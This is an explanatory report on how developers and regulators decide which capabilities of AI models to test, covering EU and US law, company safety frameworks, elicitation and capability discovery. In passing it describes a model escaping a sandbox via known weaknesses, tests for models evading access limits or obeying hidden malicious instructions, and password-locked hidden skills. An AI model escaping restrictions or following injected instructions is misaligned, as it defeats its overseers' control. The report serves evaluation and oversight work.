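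The discussion paper suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a model developer would give the FDA information about its model. Device makers could cite the file in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective. Innolitics reports that the FDA acknowledges developers' "limited incentive to disclose", which seems a serious weakness in a voluntary scheme.

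Testing a model on its own can also miss skills, because a product can make a model more capable as well as less. MAI-DxO made models better at medical diagnosis, and a new toolkit made older Anthropic models better at network attacks. A developer therefore has to test a model with tools like the ones customers will add, and will sometimes guess wrong about what those are.

### A coding assistant, tested both ways

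Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a customer's code, fixes bugs and runs commands. It uses a leading general-purpose model from another developer. The company's statement of purpose suggests a sensible list of tests:

- whether the assistant fixes real bugs without breaking anything else, as SWE-bench Verified measures
- whether its code contains common security flaws
- whether it deletes or changes files outside the task
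- whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the code it reads
- whether it works equally well in the programming languages that customers use

Someone who started from what such models have turned out to be good at would write a different list:

- whether the model can find unknown flaws in other people's software
- whether it can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, as ExploitGym measures
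- whether it can take over a simulated company network
- how well it answers expert questions on virology and hazardous chemistry
- how far it shifts people's political views in conversation
- whether it gets around limits on its own access

The two lists overlap only slightly. An assistant that changes files it shouldn't touch has much the same fault as a model that escapes its restrictions, and finding flaws could go on either list because many customers would pay for it. But nothing in the stated purpose suggests testing for skills in exploits, networks, virology, chemistry or politics.

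The omission would matter when the company upgrades its model. A coding company that switched from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and reran only its first list of tests would learn whether bug fixing had improved, but not that the new model was about six times as likely to write a full exploit in the Firefox test. The company could still read Anthropic's result, but only because Anthropic had tested for more than any one customer's intended use.

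The company can take the developer's results and check which of those skills a user can get through the finished assistant, so it doesn't need to repeat the whole second list. Restrictions work best on skills far from the product's purpose. If the assistant answers virology questions in its chat window, the company would lose almost nothing by blocking them, because no customer bought it for that. Exploit writing, the coding assistant's most worrying skill, is harder to block because it is close to the product's purpose. Fixing a security flaw often involves showing how to trigger it, so a strict filter would get in the way of paying customers.

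Even a perfect filter would protect only this product. An attacker could use the same model through another company's software, so it is worth testing the model once, at its source.

### How European law divides the work

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, which are roughly what this section has called products, and another for general-purpose models. The strictest system rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of these systems to identify the risks of using them for their intended purpose and to estimate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines that as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

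The testing rules are narrower. Tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, using metrics and thresholds that suit that purpose. Providers must also use testing to choose their safeguards, which could include testing for misuse, but Article 9 doesn't explicitly require them to test for skills beyond the intended purpose.

The EU AI Act's definition of intended purpose names the provider, so the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) seems too harsh in saying that the Act doesn't explain whose intention counts when deciding what is misuse. The bigger problem is that a company can become the provider without meaning to. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI’s Intended Purpose Could Define Companies’ EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant for filtering job applications, but someone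 at a customer does it anyway. The customer may have changed the system's purpose and taken on a high-risk provider's duties.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It ties this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and to large-scale effects on areas such as public health and security. The text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate the model, attack it themselves to look for systemic risks, and assess and reduce risks that may come from its development, sale or use. It never mentions intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that these duties apply whether the developer offers the model alone or inside a product.

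The European Commission says both sets of rules can apply to a coding assistant that acts as an agent. But coding isn't an obvious high-risk use, so the main testing duties would probably fall on the model's developer. If a product's stated purpose is harmless enough, the high-risk testing rules don't apply to it at all.

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the first set of changes to the Act, took effect on July 27 and postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems inside other products. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards they need before the rules apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

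The rules for general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI. As of December 2026, the EU can therefore enforce duties to test the most advanced models regardless of purpose, but its duties to test high-risk systems for their intended purpose will not apply for at least another year.

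### The risks that the EU code names

Model developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires developers who sign up to assess four risks every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Three of these risks correspond to specialist skills in chemistry and biology, exploit writing, and persuasion.

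Early drafts also included violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the drafters moved these to a group that developers must address only if they find them. They reasoned that a model's developer can't know all the ways other companies will build on it, so those companies should take responsibility. This is close to the split in the coding example, where the product maker judges whatever depends on the setting and the model developer tests for dangerous skills.

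The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers only models, but it says an assessment should take account of the software that others may foreseeably connect to a model and the computing resources available when it runs. A developer that tested a model with no tools and little computing power would fall short of that.

The code also requires developers to look for risks beyond the four. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that developers must compile a list of risks from broad categories, including public health, safety, public security and society. This may be the code's most useful requirement for skills that nobody planned, though a developer could satisfy it with a fairly superficial search.

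### American law

The FDA still bases its approach on a product's intended use. Its August 2026 paper sets no requirements, and the comment period closed on October 19. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that separate guidance from January 2026 could let some uses of language models in radiology fall outside the device rules. The FDA's approach is reasonable for a product sold to diagnose disease, but it can do little about a general chatbot that people use for the same purpose.

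California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, focuses on the model instead of its intended use. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law doesn't prescribe a set of tests.

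*California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk without reference to a model's intended use. The risk is that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Storage matters because thieves can steal an unreleased model. The harm must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model escaping its developer's or user's control. Unlike the European code, the law doesn't list persuasion. It also may not cover cases where a person closely directs a model as it writes an exploit, because of the oversight condition.

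New York's RAISE Act now largely follows California's frontier AI law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would change it, then signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the heaviest duties now fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that the maximum penalty for a first violation dropped from $10 million to $1 million. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says the act focuses on catastrophes, while most state AI laws deal with matters such as discrimination and decisions about consumers.

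Both state laws face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025, in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Laws that cover more than a model's intended use mostly rely on what is foreseeable. The AI Act refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk. After Mythos Preview, no developer of a strong programming model could plausibly call exploit writing unforeseeable. But if no model has yet shown a skill, a developer that never looked for it could argue that it had no reason to expect the skill.

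## How do developers choose what to test, and how can they find what they missed?

Developers make most of the choices about what to test themselves, because no law gives them a complete list of skills. The largest companies set out their choices in safety frameworks. These frameworks list the fields where a model could do severe damage, define a threshold of skill in each, and describe the protections the company plans to add once a model reaches that threshold. A company may also test skills outside those fields, but it has made no promise about what it will do with the results.

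### Three companies' lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all cover chemical and biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. They differ on most other fields.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes, with nuclear and radiological weapons |
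| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating people | No | No, since 2025 | Yes, as an exploratory threshold |
| Models that undermine human control | Yes | No separate category | Yes, at a lower "tracked" level |

OpenAI's list may soon change. After early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" cyber threshold, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

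Anthropic said in a February 2026 report that it favours threats that are likely, could do great damage, and to which AI clearly adds something. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or mild, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change that. OpenAI selects only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

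These are sensible ways to rank known threats, but they make developers less likely to test for skills that nobody has seen yet. A new skill has no history of causing harm, and it often can't count as measurable until someone suspects it and builds a test.

The companies can add fields later. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and says it keeps looking for other fields with severe risks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them, and the company publishes a log of them.

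### Persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, from 2023, but dropped it in the April 2025 version. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety and security experts were divided over the update as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary of the 2024 version, lists autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, but not manipulation. Anthropic considered persuasion but left it out. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) recognises the risk in a footnote but calls the skill "not yet sufficiently understood" to include.

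The experiments on persuasion give each company some support. A conversation with a leading model shifts opinions more than one with a champion debater, but most of the effect fades within months. Such an effect is measurable but hardly immediate or irreversible, which may be why persuasion didn't fit OpenAI's new criteria. Google DeepMind's threshold allows for slower harm, since it covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people.

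Developers can also test a field that isn't on their list. Anthropic had outside groups test Mythos Preview for harmful manipulation, cyber skill, loss of control and weapons. The European code of practice names the same four risks, so the law may now affect what a company tests as much as its own framework does.

### Cyber skill and Anthropic's policy

As commentators have observed, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its cyber skills, for which the company's own policy set no threshold. The policy in force in April 2026 had four thresholds, all for other risks. According to a footnote in the model's system card, the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

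But Anthropic had already considered cyber operations. It was the only entry on a list, in the company's 2025 policy, of skills that needed investigation but did not yet have a threshold. In that entry, Anthropic mentioned "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains", which means combining flaws that nobody has reported, and suggested limiting access to such a model or releasing it in phases. Within a year it had a model that could do this, and it responded largely as it had suggested. By then it had rewritten the policy and left cyber off the new list of thresholds.

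Participants in an online discussion, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, disagreed about what the footnote shows. Some thought it shows that the policy failed to control the release. Others thought the policy covers broader dangers and that Anthropic dealt with a narrower one separately. The second reading is fair to Anthropic, but the policy still had no cyber threshold, so the company could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without crossing one. The restriction depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time.

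In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report still had no cyber chapter or formal cyber rating, although cyber was the biggest cause of changes since the previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. In practice, Anthropic handles cyber model by model. In June it released one new model in two forms, and it says the general-use form, Fable 5, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity.

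### When does a company run the full set of tests?

Anthropic's rules used to set numerical thresholds for when to run a full assessment. Under the 2025 policy, it ran one when a model showed a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic lengthened it because the shorter schedule led to rushed work.

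The current policy has no such numbers for individual models. Anthropic publishes a report on all its public models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model (one of the most capable available). To decide whether a later version needs another full assessment, its staff look at the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and sometimes run lighter versions of the specialist tests. OpenAI applies its framework to the frontier models it plans to release. Most other large developers have a similar rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine company policies cover how often to test and seven cover elicitation.

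These rules treat general capability as a warning sign, but a model's specialist skills may not match its general capability. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2026, is a mild example. Because it was not a frontier model, Anthropic (2026) tested its chemical and biological skills only with automated tests, without human experts or participants. Anthropic concluded that the model fell below the company's threshold for novel weapons, partly because stronger models also fell below it. Yet Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test of predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

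Haiku 5.5 then struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, so Anthropic's conclusion is probably right. But Anthropic only knew about the surprising result because it had run a specialist test on the model, even though the model's general ability gave little reason to run one.

Developers can also test a model on a schedule, as well as when they make a new version. A model can become more dangerous while its parameters stay the same, because its users can build better tools for it.

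### A weak result may reflect weak effort

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a kernel, a small and heavily used program, run faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with the standard tools and 427 times faster with an experimental set. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one as equivalent to 40 hours. The experimental tools therefore moved Opus 4.6 from just below the eight-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark. Mythos Preview reached 399 times with the standard tools, so on this task better tools helped more than a new model did. These are best results, so luck may have contributed.

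The gains from more effort vary a lot between tasks. Codex's score on writing short programs more than doubled when it had a hundred tries instead of one, and rose by about a third with further fine-tuning. MAI-DxO helped GPT-5.5 with difficult diagnoses but not with typical emergency cases. So testers can't add the same margin to every score. Anthropic's earliest policy required a standard margin, with tests designed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous threshold. The company later dropped the number because it couldn't confidently predict the right margin. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones and can adjust them if progress speeds up.

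Ordinary mistakes in testing also lower scores. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited its models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even models that could handle a million. In a log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

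This matters more when others might try harder than the developer. Google DeepMind doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort than it does into using models for AI research, so its own progress is good evidence of what the models can do there. The same argument doesn't work for hacking, because a criminal group or a government may spend far more on one attack than a developer spends on one test.

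#### Putting a limit on what was missed

Statistics can limit how often a model would succeed under the same conditions. If it fails all n independent attempts, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 250 failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1.2%. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit doesn't apply to attempts with better tools.

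To find abilities that a test missed, a tester can raise the computing budget in steps and see whether the score levels off. The outside groups that tested Mythos Preview's cyber skills found that the model's performance was still improving at their token limit, so Anthropic calls those results lower bounds. A tester can also fine-tune the model on a few examples. If the score rises sharply, the original score was a poor guide to what a determined user could achieve.

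Testers can also estimate how often they miss skills. Colleagues train a copy of the model to show some skill only when the prompt contains a password, and the testers then try to draw out the skill without knowing the password. The share of planted skills they find, such as eight out of ten, is only a rough guide to how many natural ones they would find, because a planted skill may be easier or harder to draw out.

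### Searching for skills that nobody listed

All the methods so far require someone to choose a skill to test. Lu, Hu and Clune proposed a way around this in *Automated Capability Discovery* (2025). One model, called the scientist, invents a task and a way to mark the answers. A second model, called the subject, attempts the task. The two can be copies of the same model. The scientist then uses the results to propose a task that differs from earlier ones. After many rounds, software groups the tasks into broader areas.

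Lu, Hu and Clune tried this method on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of tasks in dozens of areas and revealed surprising successes and failures. In surveys, people mostly agreed with the automated scores.

The method is cheap and covers a wide range of tasks, but it is limited to tasks the scientist model can generate and answers it can grade. The model's agreement with ordinary people on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that it could grade an answer about a failed virology experiment. The method should work better for programming than for persuasion, because testing persuasion would still require recruiting participants.

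Nobody knows how many skills such a search misses, because there is no complete list to compare it with. Running two independent searches would give an estimate. If one finds a skills, the other finds b, and m appear in both, the total is roughly

N ≈ ab / m.

Suppose one search finds 30 skills, the other finds 24, and 18 appear in both. The estimated total is 40. Together the searches found 36, which leaves about four undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since a skill that is hard for one search to find will usually be hard for the other. Two searches run by similar models would miss many of the same skills, so comparing an automated search with a human one would be better.

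#### Experts with no fixed script

Anthropic gave some outside partners an early copy of Mythos Preview to test as they liked. In one test, the model had to work out the five main insights behind an unpublished machine-learning project. It found four, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, build and test those four. In another test, Mythos Preview was good at using known weaknesses to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, but found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly set up.

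This kind of testing can reveal things that a benchmark would miss, but the partners were free to explore only within the two fields Anthropic had asked them to look at, AI research and cyber skills, which it was already watching. To find a skill that isn't on its list, a company would need to give the model to specialists in fields it isn't worried about, such as accountants or civil engineers, and ask what surprised them.

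Experts also raise false alarms. In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When the company followed up on each claim, it found that the contribution was smaller than first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

#### Learning from real use

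Once a model is public, millions of people try it on tasks that no tester would have thought of. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts involved in malicious hacking to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Unlike a single case, a collection like this can show which techniques are common.

Real use can also correct a developer's ideas about where the danger lies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says the risk is more pronounced across the whole course of an attack, where AI lets attackers work faster and more widely with fewer resources, than in writing exploits at scale, which many commentators focus on. If the report is right, the tests that show the most dramatic jump measure only part of the problem. But its cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so they don't show how attackers would use a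 stronger exploit writer such as Mythos Preview.

This evidence arrives after release, when some harm may already have happened. It also covers only misuse that the company notices. The August commentary reports that a gap in Anthropic's automatic filters for chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months. Developers of open-weight models usually can't see how people use their models.

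#### A broad screen, then deeper tests

Developers could also give each new model a short test in many fields and compare each score with the one predicted from the model's general ability. They would then run a full test in any field where the model did much better than predicted. Google DeepMind similarly uses general benchmarks and lighter specialist tests to decide whether to run a full assessment, but only for the fields on its list. Anthropic looks for departures from the trend in its overall index, but this could miss a jump in one field.

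The main choice is how far a score must be from its predicted value to count as a departure. Suppose a company screens 40 fields and scores normally scatter around their predicted values with a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows the chance of catching a skill whose true level is 2 standard deviations above its predicted value.

| Departure that triggers a full test | False alarms per model | Chance of catching the skill |
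|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 6.3 | 84% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.9 | 50% |

The stricter rule saves about five full tests per model but misses half the skills of that size. Either rule would fail if the short test gave no credit for partial success or was already saturated. Anthropic says Mythos Preview saturated many of its most objective tests, so the company relied more on noisy trends and staff impressions.

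### Cost and coverage

The laboratory trial with beginners took eight weeks, and tests of persuasion can need thousands of people per model. No developer could run full tests like these in 40 fields for every release.

Anthropic makes a similar argument for its short list. It expects to develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by "spreading ourselves thin", and hopes some of those safeguards will carry over to other risks. This is a good reason to limit the most expensive tests and strictest commitments to a few fields, but a weaker reason to limit screening, which costs far less per field.

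Critiques of the frameworks identify different weaknesses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises moderate concerns about OpenAI's thresholds, especially for cyber, and criticizes the framework for including almost nothing about the tests themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports most of the company's latest changes but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Both criticisms matter for unlisted skills, because adding a field to the list doesn't help much if the test is poor or nobody outside the company can check the result.

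There is also some evidence that fixed lists draw attention away from common harms. CyberScoop lists seven areas of misuse in Anthropic's threat report: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival one). Only biological misuse clearly matches one of the company's four thresholds. Anthropic can fairly reply that the thresholds are for catastrophes, which fraud is not, and that it has separate rules against the other uses.

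That reply works less well for a skill whose worst effects nobody has worked out yet. Anthropic had cyber on its list of skills to investigate and was already testing for it, so it noticed when Mythos Preview improved. Developers could more easily miss a new skill in a field that no one was watching. They could make untested fields easier to identify by publishing the full list of what they screened for in each model, including the fields where they found nothing.
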